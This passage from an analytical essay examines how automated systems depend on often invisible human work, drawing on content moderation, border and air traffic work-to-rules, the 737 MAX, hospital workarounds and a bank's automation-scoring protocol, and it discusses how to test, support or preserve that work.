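YouTube made several other changes in the same months. It chose to accept lower accuracy on violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled, so some of the extra mistakes came from a stricter setting rather than directly from the reviewers' absence. It also stopped issuing strikes, which are penalties against a channel, for most videos that the software removed alone. That gave people less reason to appeal. The company assigned extra staff to appeals, and in June it changed how it counted them, according to Google's *YouTube Community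 Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. The size of the increase in removals also depends on the baseline. YouTube had removed 8,988,500 videos in the same quarter of 2019, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020), and removals rose by only 27% from that figure.

Whether YouTube failed this unplanned withdrawal test depends on the standard. The software probably coped if the aim was only to take down harmful videos quickly, but the system depended on its reviewers if it also had to leave up videos that broke no rules. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that software was the first to detect 95% of the videos removed. That figure doesn't show that reviewers were unnecessary, because it measures how videos were found, not who decided whether they broke the rules.

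At Facebook, the results varied by subject. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, reported that with fewer reviewers, the company acted on less content about suicide and self-injury. Rosen told reporters that some of this material was too graphic for people to review at home with their families around them (Facebook, *Press Call Transcript*, 2020). The number of posts Facebook acted on fell from 1.7 million in the first quarter to 911,000 in the second. It had been 5 million in the last quarter of 2019, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide*. Most of the fall therefore came in the first quarter of 2020, when reviewers were at work until March, so their absence cannot explain all of it.

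Over the same months, the number of posts Facebook acted on as hate speech rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million. Facebook credited improvements in its detection software, including an expansion into more languages. But a rise in removals doesn't show that the software made good decisions, and the usual ways of checking were only partly available.

Facebook could not always offer appeals. Instagram, which it owns, offered none in the second quarter, according to EFF, a digital-rights group that campaigns for better appeals. In the first quarter, users had successfully appealed against 16,200 removals for child nudity and sexual exploitation. In the second, Instagram restored ten posts. Removals in this category had roughly halved, so wrongful removals may have fallen too, but they are unlikely to have fallen by more than 99.9%. Most of the mistakes probably went uncorrected because users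 could not report them.

Facebook did find some errors without appeals. On its main site, it restored 533,000 posts that it had removed as terrorist content, up from 199,200 the quarter before. But it stopped estimating how much violent and sexual material remained on the site, because it put its effort into removing content instead. A planned withdrawal test needs a way to measure errors that doesn't rely on the people who have stopped work. The company could, for instance, keep a small separate team to judge a random sample of decisions.

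### Following the manual at the Canadian border

A *work-to-rule* is a protest in which staff follow written procedures exactly and do nothing extra. In principle, this withdraws only the informal part of the job, so it tests whether the official procedures are enough to keep the system running.

Canadian border staff began a work-to-rule at 6 a.m. on Friday 6 August 2021. It involved nearly 9,000 employees, according to PSAC's *9,000 Canada Border Services Agency employees to begin job action Friday*. In *FB Work-to-Rule*, the union acknowledged that officers had "used discretion to reduce wait times and workloads" and told them to follow the manual instead. They were to ask every mandatory question and stop helping people with forms or with ArriveCAN, an app that travellers had to complete before they reached the border. Helping with ArriveCAN had been compensation work, because some people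 could not manage the app alone.

By the afternoon, trucks were waiting three hours and 45 minutes at a crossing in Surrey, British Columbia, according to CJME's *Border workers start job action as contract negotiations continue* (2021). Warburton reported for Reuters that the wait there was more than five hours by the evening. The wait was two and a half hours at the Ambassador Bridge between Windsor and Detroit, the busiest land crossing between Canada and the United States. At two other bridges, trucks waited two hours or more while cars had only slight delays.

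These delays are consistent with a dependency on officers' discretion, but the protest did not test that dependency in isolation. The union also told officers to refuse voluntary overtime and suggested that colleagues all take their breaks together, which would slow any border post whatever its manual required. But officers were also to stop collecting duties and taxes, which probably shortened some stops. Canada was about to ease its pandemic travel restrictions, so traffic may have been unusual. The action also lasted less than a day. V. Alexander's *Canada Border Officers To Strike As Of Friday* (2021) reports that it ended late that Friday with a tentative agreement. Without figures for normal waits on a Friday in August, nobody can tell how many of those hours the protest added.

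Refusing overtime can by itself have a large effect. When Austrian train drivers refused to work it in October 2002, the railway had to cancel 80 to 100 trains a day in the east of the country. Eurofound's *Dispute over railway restructuring* (2002) describes this as a work-to-rule too, but it tested the railway's dependence on overtime rather than the effect of following every rule. The railway's 4,300 drivers worked about a million hours of overtime a year, about 230 each, and the timetable could not run without it.

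A work-to-rule can also reveal that a system copes only because people break a rule that exists for good reason. In July 1968 the leader of PATCO, a new union of American air traffic controllers, said that supervisors had been fitting in more traffic by letting aircraft fly closer together than official standards allowed. From then on, the union's members would "go by the procedures in the manual", according to the government chronology quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2008).

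On 19 July, 1,927 aircraft around New York were late taking off or landing, some by three hours. The same chronology, in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007), says that the slowdown made the congestion worse but that the root cause was a neglected system facing heavy holiday traffic. Kraus and Hubbard, in *From Flow Control to Air Traffic Flow Management*, report that airport delays rose 30% nationwide that summer, which they blame on rising demand and airlines scheduling too many flights as well as on the slowdown. The 30% therefore doesn't measure how much the system relied on close spacing. If the union was right about the supervisors, some of the lost capacity should never have existed.

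About 11,400 of 17,272 air traffic controllers, roughly two-thirds of the workforce, went on strike in August 1981. Yet NTSB's *Air Traffic Control System*, an inquiry by the federal accident investigator, found that capacity stayed between 75% and 83% of the pre-strike airline schedule. The share of staff who stop work is therefore a poor guide to the share of output that will be lost. The system still depended on the strikers to run a full timetable, because those still working could not replace them completely.

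### The pilots' expected response on the Boeing 737 MAX

Some dependencies involve so little work that an inventory or timesheet would probably miss them. Boeing 737 MAX pilots had to respond correctly to a rare fault, perhaps once in a career. Boeing had considered this response and tested part of it.

The aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing countered this with software called MCAS, which moved the stabiliser (the small horizontal wing at the tail) to bring the nose down. MCAS acted when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. If the pilots corrected the movement and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

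Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS acted when it should not. In NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), investigators list four of the assumptions behind that assessment:

- The crew would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls.
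- Trained crews would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing rated the hazard "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determined how strict the safety requirements were for the design, procedures and training.

Boeing did test pilots' responses in a simulator. It moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have, so the pilots felt heavier controls and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. But it did not simulate a faulty sensor, because it wanted to study the response "regardless of underlying cause". The test therefore left out the warnings that the same faulty sensor would also set off in a real aircraft: the *stick shaker*, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

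Pilots met the full set of warnings on three flights. On the first, in October 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia eventually switched off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser. When they switched it back on, the problem returned, so they switched it off again and trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight. On the aircraft's next flight, a different crew countered more than 20 automatic nose-down movements over six minutes but did not fully counter the last few. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

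The third flight was an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Four months earlier, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had ordered a flight manual change that described the fault and included an instruction to leave the motor switched off. The crew discussed the switches, and the flight data indicate that the pilots used them. But the nose was still trimmed downwards, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. The data indicate that the motor was on again shortly before the crash, and MCAS moved the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died.

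The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots' responses. The NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports and stressed that it had not analysed the accident pilots' actions, so its finding concerns the test and not who was to blame for the crashes. The problem extended beyond Boeing, because FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond correctly. A joint FAA and industry study had warned in 2002 that the methods for checking such assumptions needed improvement.

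The first Lion Air crew's safe arrival showed that a crew could manage the fault, but not that most crews would, so counting only outcomes could easily have given false reassurance. A better test would introduce the faulty sensor, with every alert it causes, and use ordinary airline pilots who don't know what is coming. It would measure how long they take to find the right procedure and what happens to the aircraft in the meantime. The NTSB recommended that Boeing and other manufacturers consider all the alerts a crew might face, and that the FAA develop sound methods for testing how pilots respond.

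### Decompensation

People can also fail at a task they know well because too much of it arrives at once. Woods and Branlat's *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail* describes *decompensation* as the point at which a system exhausts its capacity to adapt while disturbances keep coming. At first, people handle the extra work by working faster, postponing other jobs or calling in colleagues. Output stays normal, so a manager who watches only output sees nothing wrong. When people run out of these options, performance can collapse quickly.

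A hypothetical taxi company with 3,000 driverless vehicles and 70 remote agents shows how this can happen. Each request takes an agent one minute, so the agents can answer 4,200 requests an hour. On a normal day, each vehicle asks for help 0.5 times an hour. That makes 1,500 requests an hour, or 36% of what the agents can handle.

Suppose a power cut makes 1,000 of the vehicles send six requests an hour, while the other 2,000 still send one every two hours. Demand is (1,000 × 6) + (2,000 × 0.5), or 7,000 requests an hour. The agents can still answer only 4,200, so the backlog grows by 2,800 an hour. After one hour, a new request waits 40 minutes for an answer. If the power returns then, the agents can answer 2,700 more requests an hour than arrive, and they clear the backlog in just over an hour.

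A third of the vehicles caused the overload, but fewer would have been enough. With 490 vehicles in trouble, the agents can just about keep up. With 491, demand exceeds their capacity. (In practice waits would lengthen somewhat earlier, because requests don't arrive at a perfectly steady rate.)

The agents' efforts can hide how close they are to this limit. If they rush and spend 45 seconds on each request instead of a minute, they can answer 5,600 an hour. They could then cope with 700 vehicles in trouble, when the whole fleet would make 5,350 requests an hour. The company's records would show no lasting backlog, even though the agents had almost no capacity left and were probably making more mistakes. At 750 vehicles, demand would reach 5,625 and a backlog would start to grow. A useful warning system would therefore track the agents' spare capacity and the time they spend on each request,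 as well as the length of the queue.

The calculation assumes that vehicles keep sending new requests while earlier ones wait. If each vehicle instead stops until an agent answers, it can have only one request in the queue, so the backlog cannot grow without limit. With the same figures and agents taking a full minute, the queue would be much smaller, settling at about 590 vehicles, each stopped in the road for about eight minutes at a time. An investigator who simulates a surge should find out whether vehicles in the real system stop or keep sending requests.

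A surge test that adds cases evenly over a week can miss failures that occur when many cases arrive at once, as can happen when a power cut affects many vehicles, like Waymo's in the San Francisco blackout.

Testing one team at a time can miss another of Woods and Branlat's patterns, in which people work at cross-purposes because what helps one group harms the whole. Kraus and Hubbard describe this happening in air traffic control before the FAA set up a national centre to coordinate traffic. A control centre with too much traffic would limit the aircraft it accepted from its neighbour. The neighbour might then limit what it accepted from the next centre to avoid its own build-up. Each decision made sense locally, but together they spread delays across the country. A surge test should therefore include the teams that will receive whatever the first team turns away.

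### Diagnostic table

| Test | What changes | What counts as a dependency | Safer way to run it | Example of a stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | People stop doing one task | Output falls below the standard and no substitute takes over in time | Save the uncorrected output and compare it with the corrected version | An error is about to reach a customer |
| Surge | Many awkward cases arrive together | Output falls below the standard because people can't keep up | Replay a bad day in a simulation, with more cases | A real case waits longer than the agreed limit |
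| Substitution | A colleague takes over with only the written instructions | The colleague's work falls below the standard | Have the regular worker check the result before release | The colleague misses the deadline for that check |
| Loss of one key person | One person becomes unreachable without warning | Output falls below the standard before anyone takes over | Give an observer a finished copy of the work in advance | One hour remains before the deadline |

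In this invented example, the invoice company can run all four tests on the Friday deletions without paying anyone twice. The clerk saves the unedited payment file for 12 weeks. Because there are no instructions, the clerk writes a one-page note for the colleague who takes the substitution test. For the last test, the clerk prepares a clean file early, gives it to the observer and goes home with their phone switched off. The standard for every test is that no supplier is paid twice and the file reaches the bank by 4 p.m.

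| Test | What happened | Dependency? |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | The 12 unedited files contained 14 duplicate payments, worth $18,900, that the bank would have paid | Yes |
| Surge | The clerk checked a practice file of twice the usual size in 25 minutes and found every duplicate | Not at twice the usual volume |
| Substitution | A colleague with the one-page note found nine of the 14 duplicates in the saved files | Yes, on the clerk's unwritten knowledge |
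| Loss of one key person | At 3 p.m. nobody had noticed that the file still needed checking, so the observer stopped the test and sent the clean copy | Yes, on this clerk |

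## Deciding whether to remove, support or keep the human work

The invoice company now knows that it depends on one clerk's Friday deletions and must decide what to do about them. It could prevent the duplicates, buy software to delete them, give the clerk a deputy and paid time for the job, or decide that a person should always check the file before it goes to the bank. Researchers disagree about which option to prefer, partly because some studied emergencies in which improvising kept people alive, while others studied everyday obstacles that improvising allowed to recur.

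### The case for letting people adapt

No designer can foresee every situation, so someone has to be able to depart from the plan. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) builds a theory of safety on this point. *Safety-I* is the familiar view that a system is safe when as little as possible goes wrong. Investigators look for the part that failed and tend to see people as the least reliable parts. *Safety-II* defines safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions, so that as much as possible goes right. If a procedure fails once in 10,000 uses, people who study only failures learn little about the other 9,999. Hollnagel and colleagues argue that those mostly go right because people adjust their work to the conditions, not because they follow the procedure to the letter.

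In one example, an emergency department has a guideline of fifty or more pages for a common complaint such as headache or asthma. At two minutes a page, a doctor who read it all for each patient would spend at least 100 minutes reading before treating each one. Doctors instead use the parts that seem to fit the patient.

Hollnagel and colleagues say that the same adjustments produce both good and bad outcomes, so Safety-II does not imply that every departure from procedure is good. They want to keep many of the older methods, and they expect well-engineered settings such as factories to need fewer adjustments than hospitals. Their paper is an argument and does not measure how many good outcomes depended on somebody adjusting the work.

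The engineer David Woods, who helped found resilience engineering, is more concerned with events the plan didn't allow for. He uses the term *graceful extensibility* for a system's ability to stretch its capacity when a surprise pushes it past its limits. The opposite is brittleness, or sudden collapse at the limit. In *Dr. David D. Woods*, a 2021 interview in Increment, he says that no unit can have enough of this ability by itself. An emergency department facing mass casualties needs staff and space from the rest of the hospital. Neighbouring departments have to notice that it is running out, and they have to build the ability to help before the crisis.

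Hospitals in Taiwan had to stretch in this way on 27 June 2015, when cornstarch powder exploded at a water-park party. The explosion injured 499 people, whose burns covered an average of 44% of the body. Within six hours, the injured had reached 36 hospitals. Chuang, Woods and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking preparedness planning in disaster emergency care*, used records and interviews to reconstruct the night at four of these hospitals.

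The nearest hospital's crowded emergency department had 43 patients when the first burn patients arrived and 88 about two hours later. Staff opened meeting rooms and shower rooms so people with lighter burns could rinse them. A young doctor from another department guessed that the burn ointment would run out and asked suppliers for an urgent delivery. At a hospital with no burn specialists, a vice-president saw an early news report and began calling in managers before the official alert came.

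Chuang and colleagues identified 19 types of adaptation and found that most came from individual initiative rather than a rehearsed plan. Of the 499 people injured, 15 (3%) died, a rate the researchers call remarkable by international standards. The average age of the injured was 23, which probably helped, and nobody can know how many would have died if staff had kept to the plan. Improvising also left all four hospitals with duplicate or incomplete patient identities, which is dangerous when several people need different drugs.

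Toyota gives its assembly workers a formal way to interrupt the plan. A worker who notices something odd pulls a cord, which lights a numbered lamp and calls a team leader. According to the company's own description, quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), the line keeps moving to a "fixed position", where everyone finishes the current job, and stops there only if the problem remains. The short delay gives the leader time to help and keeps the workstations in step if the line does stop.

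Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007) repeats a BBC report about a Toyota worker in Georgetown, Kentucky, who pulled the cord because a seatbelt fitting would not screw in properly. Her colleagues gathered round, found the cause and fixed it. Workers at that plant pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled it twice a week. These figures are not adjusted for plant size, but size is very unlikely to explain a thousandfold difference.

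The BBC blamed generations of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. Jeff Liker, a co-author of *Toyota Culture*, told the blog that this was accurate but incomplete. A cord is of little use unless someone has time to come when a worker pulls it. Ford had created team leaders to do this, but its finance staff threatened to abolish the role unless Dearborn outperformed a plant that had no team leaders.

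### The case against relying on adaptation

Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, watched 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours. They had chosen eight of the hospitals because they were known for excellent nursing. They recorded 194 failures, of which 166 were obstacles such as missing supplies, missing information or broken equipment. The rest were mistakes or unnecessary tasks.

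One night a nurse ran out of clean linen, so she took some from another unit, with extra sets for her colleagues. Her patients got clean beds, but the other unit now had less linen, and nothing suggests that the people who supplied the linen learned that her unit had run out. Nurses did only what they needed to carry on for 93% of the obstacles in Tucker and Edmondson's study. They did anything about the cause in only 7%, even though the study counted just mentioning the problem to someone who could act on it.

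The nurses spent an average of 33 minutes of each eight-hour shift coping with failures that the hospitals could have removed. Most of the problems were not difficult, but the hospitals gave nurses little time to look into causes, managers were often absent, and most of the nurses interviewed thought their manager expected them to cope alone. Many also felt proud when they did. Asking for help could make a nurse look incompetent, so nurses often turned to people they knew well instead of those best placed to solve the problem.

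A third of the observation took place at one small hospital, and the study is more than 20 years old, so 33 minutes is no guide to nursing today. The pattern is more important than the number. Fetching the linen was right at the time, but doing nothing more about the problem caused harm.

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, describe how an organisation can get stuck in this condition. They call it the *capability trap*. When output falls short, managers press people to work harder, and people find the time by cutting maintenance, improvement and learning. Output recovers for a while. Then the neglected equipment and skills get worse, output falls again, and the pressure returns:

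```
Output falls short  ------->  Pressure to work harder
        ^                               |
        |                               v
Equipment and skills  <-----  Less time for maintenance,
     get worse                improvement and learning
```

An invented example shows how little it takes to start the loop. A team has 40 hours a week to deal with faults, and one new fault appears every week. Each unrepaired fault needs an hour of quick fixes a week, and a permanent repair takes ten hours. With 30 unrepaired faults, the team has ten hours left for repairs, just enough to keep the number steady. With 29, it has 11 hours left and slowly gets ahead.

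Now suppose the manager cancels repairs for two weeks to meet a deadline. The team gains 21 hours for the deadline, but the number of faults rises from 29 to 31. Quick fixes then leave only nine hours a week for repairs, so new faults arrive slightly faster than the team can remove old ones. In about six months, quick fixes take up all 40 hours. To recover, the team has to find extra hours or leave some faults unpatched while it repairs others, so its results will probably get worse before they get better.

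Managers can misread why a process is performing poorly. In *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors*, Repenning and Sterman studied one firm's attempt to improve two of its main processes. The outcome depended heavily on what managers blamed for poor results and on the delay between investing in an improvement and seeing the benefit. A manager who blames lazy staff and adds pressure will see output rise within days, which seems to confirm the diagnosis, while the damage comes later and looks like a separate problem.

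*The Capability Trap* extends the idea to the American health system and a fatal bridge collapse in Minneapolis. A theory that fits so many cases can suggest what to look for, but it cannot show that a particular team is in the trap. It would be better evidence if the team's hours spent on quick fixes kept rising while its hours spent on repairs fell.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a different danger, *normalisation of deviance*, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle disaster. People come to accept a departure from what they once expected because nothing terrible has followed. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to erode them. When boosters came back with eroded rings, engineers analysed the damage and judged it an acceptable risk. Each safe landing made the next launch easier to justify.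 On a very cold morning in January 1986, a joint failed and all seven people aboard *Challenger* died.

Vaughan found that engineers and managers had largely followed NASA's rules. They recorded the O-ring erosion and discussed it in official reviews. Reporting therefore gives little protection if the people who receive the reports have grown used to the problem.

### Four questions that settle most of the dispute

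Both sides would want the nurse to get linen to her patients and the hospital not to run out every week. An investigator can settle much of the disagreement by asking whether the trigger recurs, whether anyone can repair it, whether the work harms the person doing it, and whether word of it reaches someone who can act.

| Case | Does the trigger recur? | Can someone repair it? | Does the work harm the worker? | Does anyone who could act hear of it? |
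|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse borrows linen | Yes | Yes | It takes time and, with many similar tasks, wears her out | Rarely |
| Hospitals improvise after an explosion | Not in the same form | Not during the emergency | A night of overwork | Yes, afterwards |
| A Toyota worker pulls the cord | Often | Usually | Little, if the leader is helpful | Yes, at once |
| Engineers accept damaged rings | Yes | Yes, by redesign | No, but it endangered the crew | Yes, but they accepted it |

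Linen runs out in much the same way each time, so the hospital learns little when nurses solve the problem again. No earlier repair could have removed the need to improvise after the explosion, although larger stocks of ointment would have helped. The rocket joints show that the third question has to include harm to other people.

Toyota's practice satisfies both sides because pulling the andon cord deals with today's fault and also records it, so workers can adapt freely without hiding problems. According to Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026), team leaders are supposed to use quiet periods to investigate the causes of earlier calls. Toyota UK's *Andon* similarly describes analysing how often problems occur and what kind they are.

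### Four actions

**Repairing the cause** makes sense when the same trigger keeps returning and removing it would take less work than the quick fixes. In one case Tucker and Edmondson observed, an inexperienced nurse moved a sleeping two-year-old from intensive care to the cancer ward and left him on his specialised bed, which intensive care soon wanted back. Besides returning the bed, the cancer nurse rang the intensive care manager and explained what had happened, so that the manager could talk to the inexperienced nurse. If recovering a bed takes two people 15 minutes and happens once a week, it uses 26 hours a year, whereas a phone call and a word with the staff might take one hour.

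She began by saying that she did not want to get anyone in trouble, which suggests how unusual the call was. Repairs also need protected time, because a manager who asks staff to find causes without giving them hours to do it only adds to their work.

**Automation suits a task** that is frequent, follows a clear rule and produces errors that are easy to notice and reverse. The 40 hours a week of retyping at the invoice company fit this description. If the company switches on the supplier's electronic feed and looking after it takes three hours a week, the company's total falls from 80 hours to 43, or 35% of the 123 hours that the work took by hand. This cuts labour by more than half, which was impossible under the residual-work threshold while the exceptions took so long. Little skill is lost, because a new clerk could learn the retyping in a morning if the feed failed.

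The clerks' other 20 hours on exceptions are a poor candidate for the same treatment until somebody knows what the work involves. Some of that time goes to unusual cases, such as suspicious changes of bank details, where a wrong decision may be hard to reverse.

An organisation should **staff the work and pay for it openly** when it will keep coming, needs judgement and arrives at unpredictable times. Toyota's team leaders are the clearest example. Lean Blog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012) reports that there was about one leader for every eight workers, ready to answer calls within seconds. Workers there pulled the cords almost constantly, but the line rarely stopped. Someone who counted only the parts that leaders made would see a ninth wage for little production. Ford's finance department seems to have reasoned much like this.

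Work that a company staffs openly becomes declared oversight instead of compensation load. It may take as many hours as before, but managers can now see what it costs, compare that with the cost of a repair, and plan for busy days.

**Deliberately keeping the human work** makes sense when surprises are rare, the consequences are serious, and software might fail for the same reason as the system it is meant to rescue. O'Reilly's *Ghosts in the machines* describes how Etsy, an online marketplace, divided the job of finding faults in its website between software and engineers. One program, Skyline, flagged unusual measurements but took no action. An engineer could then give a suspicious graph to a second program, Oculus, which searched for similar ones. The engineer diagnosed the fault and decided what to do.

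That essay describes much older software, and current AI models can do a good deal of diagnosis. A company should therefore set a date to review any decision to keep a task with people. Even with better models, there will still be a reason to keep people, because an AI that depends on the machines it is meant to restore can fail with them, as some of the monitoring tools did in the faulty update described at the 2017 workshop.

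A company may need to take more than one of these actions, in order. For the Friday deletions, the invoice company should name a deputy and record the ten minutes this week, because the present arrangement fails if one person is ill. Next it should find out why the payment file contains duplicates and fix the cause. The clerk should keep checking until there is good evidence that the fix worked. Four weeks in a row without duplicates would be good evidence, because the 12 saved files contained 14 duplicates, and if duplicates kept arriving at that rate and independently of one another, the chance of four such weeks would be only about 1%.

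### The Santander AI Lab's protocol

Some companies would prefer a scoring system to a discussion. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, offer one from the Santander AI Lab, a research group at the Spanish bank. It applies to whole roles and works through a series of checks, or gates, stopping at the first one that a role fails:

| Check | The role passes if | If it fails |
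|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | Automation saves at least 15% | Preserve the role |
| Loss of unwritten knowledge | The risk score is below 0.70 | Preserve the role |
| Loss of resilience | The risk score is below 0.70 | Preserve the role |
| Regulation | The risk score is below 0.70 | AI does the work and a person supervises |
| Loss of trust | The risk score is below 0.70 | AI assists and a person decides |
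| Weighted average of the four risks | The result is below 0.60 | AI does the work and a person supervises |

The company automates a role that passes every check. Each risk score runs from 0 to 1 and combines three ratings. For unwritten knowledge, 40% of the score reflects how hard the judgement is to write down, 30% how hard the skill would be to rebuild, and 30% how much depends on the work. One sample role, which needs five years' experience, has ratings of 0.59, 0.44 and 0.64. Its score is 0.56, which is below 0.70, so it passes this check.

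The lab's staff chose the weights by internal consensus in early 2026 and describe them as a matter of judgement. The final average gives 30% each to knowledge and regulation, 25% to resilience and 15% to trust. The staff also set a single threshold of 0.70 for every risk, citing regulation and the difficulty of reversing some losses. No data show that harm becomes more likely at that point, so a difference between 0.69 and 0.71 means very little. A study of past automation decisions is under way but has no results yet.

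The test cases are four stylised roles. Under the protocol, the bank would automate invoice entry, preserve the sorting of urgent software incidents, use AI to assist people who coach managers, and preserve senior reviews of software design. The arithmetic can therefore produce different answers, but these results do not show that the answers are right, because the lab also wrote the role descriptions.

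The descriptions look like prescribed work. Invoice entry scores 0.00 for unwritten knowledge, which is possible only if the job has practically no exceptions, needs no judgement or training, and is completely documented, but the invoice company's clerks handle 100 exceptions a week. Incident sorting scores 0.08, but the engineers who traced the disappearing web requests made progress because one of them remembered a recent change. A company that filled in the form from its job descriptions would miss the work that an inventory is meant to find.

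Rodríguez Arias and colleagues tested how far they could raise the thresholds before an outcome changed. Even the most sensitive of the four could be raised by about 14%. They did not test changes to the answers on the form, which can matter more. Part of the resilience score depends on whether the person in the role detects new kinds of threat. A "yes" *lowers* the risk of automating the role, although the paper argues elsewhere that people are valuable in such situations.

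The published score for incident sorting, 0.82, fits a role that does not detect new threats and hands about 5% of cases to someone else. If the same person did detect new threats, the formula would give about 0.65 and the role would pass the gate. The bank would then have less reason to protect a more useful employee. This looks like an easily corrected mistake in the form.

The protocol also has no outcome for repairing the faults that create a role. A role full of quick fixes could score highly for unwritten knowledge, and the bank would then preserve both the role and those faults. A role that fails the 15% test is also "preserved", although failing shows only that automation would save little.

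A further rule, for whole processes, triggers a warning when software does at least 80% of a process, measured by working time, unless regulation requires human involvement in one of the steps. Suppose a loan application has five steps of equal length. The warning appears if software does all five, but not if the law requires a person to supervise the credit decision and software does the other four. But that supervisor may not know how to do the other steps if the software fails. A practice run of the whole process by hand would be better evidence that the bank could recover.

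The 29 scoring questions are still a sensible checklist, and two people could answer them separately and discuss where their answers differ. The lab has not yet measured how often assessors agree.

### Skills that fade after automation

A company that keeps a human role also has to preserve the ability to do it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) provides some of the most direct evidence that AI can weaken a skill. Four centres in Poland introduced an AI tool that points out possible growths in the bowel. The study compared colonoscopies done without the tool in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4% after.

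The study covered 1,443 patients, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but it was not a randomised trial, so the later patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure, or doctors may have had less time for each one. The study does show that experienced people can get worse results within months, long before a company would think of them as out of practice.

*Consequences of discontinuing knowledge work automation* (Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, 2018) describes a case closer to the invoice company. A firm stopped using software that had handled its accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, and found that staff had lost some of the knowledge they needed to do that accounting themselves. Nobody had noticed the loss while the software worked. One firm cannot show how common this is, but the case suggests that a company won't learn about lost skills from its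 ordinary results.

Much of the other writing on the subject is argument. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* applies Bainbridge's point about fading skills to people who oversee AI. Its main figure comes from flight simulators, where pilots who had the information to catch an automated system's mistake still erred about 55% of the time. That result concerns too much trust in a machine, which can happen on the first day, before any skill has faded. The Santander protocol adds 0.03 a year to a role's knowledge risk, but that number is also an assumption.

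The two problems call for different remedies. Regular practice without the software, as Bainbridge recommended, helps with faded skill. A person who trusts the machine too much may need to see it fail. A company could find out which problem it has by giving staff a small random sample of cases without the AI's answer and comparing their results with those from before it adopted the software. Working on these cases also gives staff the practice they need. Where a mistake could hurt someone, a colleague should check the cases, or staff should work on old ones.

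A company needs to keep only the skills that somebody would have to use when the software fails, before the company could hire or retrain anyone. Recognising a duplicate payment before a 4 p.m. deadline is one of these skills, but typing order numbers is not.

### Who should bear the cost

The people who decide whether to repair a system often do not bear the burden of its faults. Tucker and Edmondson report that nine out of ten nurses they watched for a whole shift stayed late without pay, for an average of 45 minutes, and they describe many nurses as "subsidizing" the hospital. They estimate that workarounds cost a 200-bed hospital about $256,000 a year in paid nursing time. A manager can compare that sum with the price of a better linen supply, but the unpaid time isn't in any budget, so it gives the manager no reason to act.

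The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could avoid it most cheaply. For the same reason, Waymo should pay when a city's firefighters have to move its stalled cars. The company can change its software or station more roadside staff, while the city can do little to prevent the next stall.

Billing a company for the time emergency crews spend on its driverless cars may do little to change its behavior. If a crew of four spends 15 minutes on a car and each person's time costs $100 an hour, the bill is $100, which a large company would hardly notice. The bill also leaves out the harm to anyone who was waiting for that crew. A charge for each minute that a car blocks an emergency vehicle would better reflect that harm and give the company a reason to reach the car before the crew does. Cities would still need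 rules on how quickly companies must respond, because a fee can't undo the harm caused by a late ambulance.

Contractors paid per case can earn less as a system improves. Suppose a firm pays 30 cents for each case a person checks. If each case takes a minute, the worker earns $18 an hour. Better software then handles the easy cases, and the remaining ones take five minutes each. At the same rate, the worker now earns $3.60 an hour for harder work. Paying by the hour, including time spent waiting for cases, shifts the cost of the extra time back to the firm that chose the software.

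Customers are harder to compensate, since most of them lose only a few minutes at a time. One fair option is to openly offer a discount to customers who do the work. A discount is worthless to someone who cannot use the machine at all, so the company should provide a person who can help without making the customer fail first.

None of these arrangements is possible if outsiders cannot see the work. Senator Markey's questions about remote staff and PSAC's objection to ending reports on Phoenix's costs both sought to keep it visible. The World Economic Forum article proposes that rules on human oversight require a demonstrated ability to override the system, because having a reviewer present proves little. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues propose that companies date and sign every change to their thresholds and weights, so that nobody can quietly adjust the formula until it gives the cheaper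 answer.

Together, these proposals suggest a short public statement for any system that a company sells or runs as automated. It would give the human hours per unit of output, including contractors' hours, with customers' time listed separately. It would also give the share of cases in which a person changed the result, the calls on public services, and the cases the company left out. A regulator could answer the vehicle companies' objections about trade secrets and inconsistent counting by setting the definitions, collecting the details in confidence and publishing comparable totals.

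The statement should cover whole services and never individual workers. If it covered individuals, they might stop reporting their workarounds, and the published load would fall even though they were doing the same amount of work.
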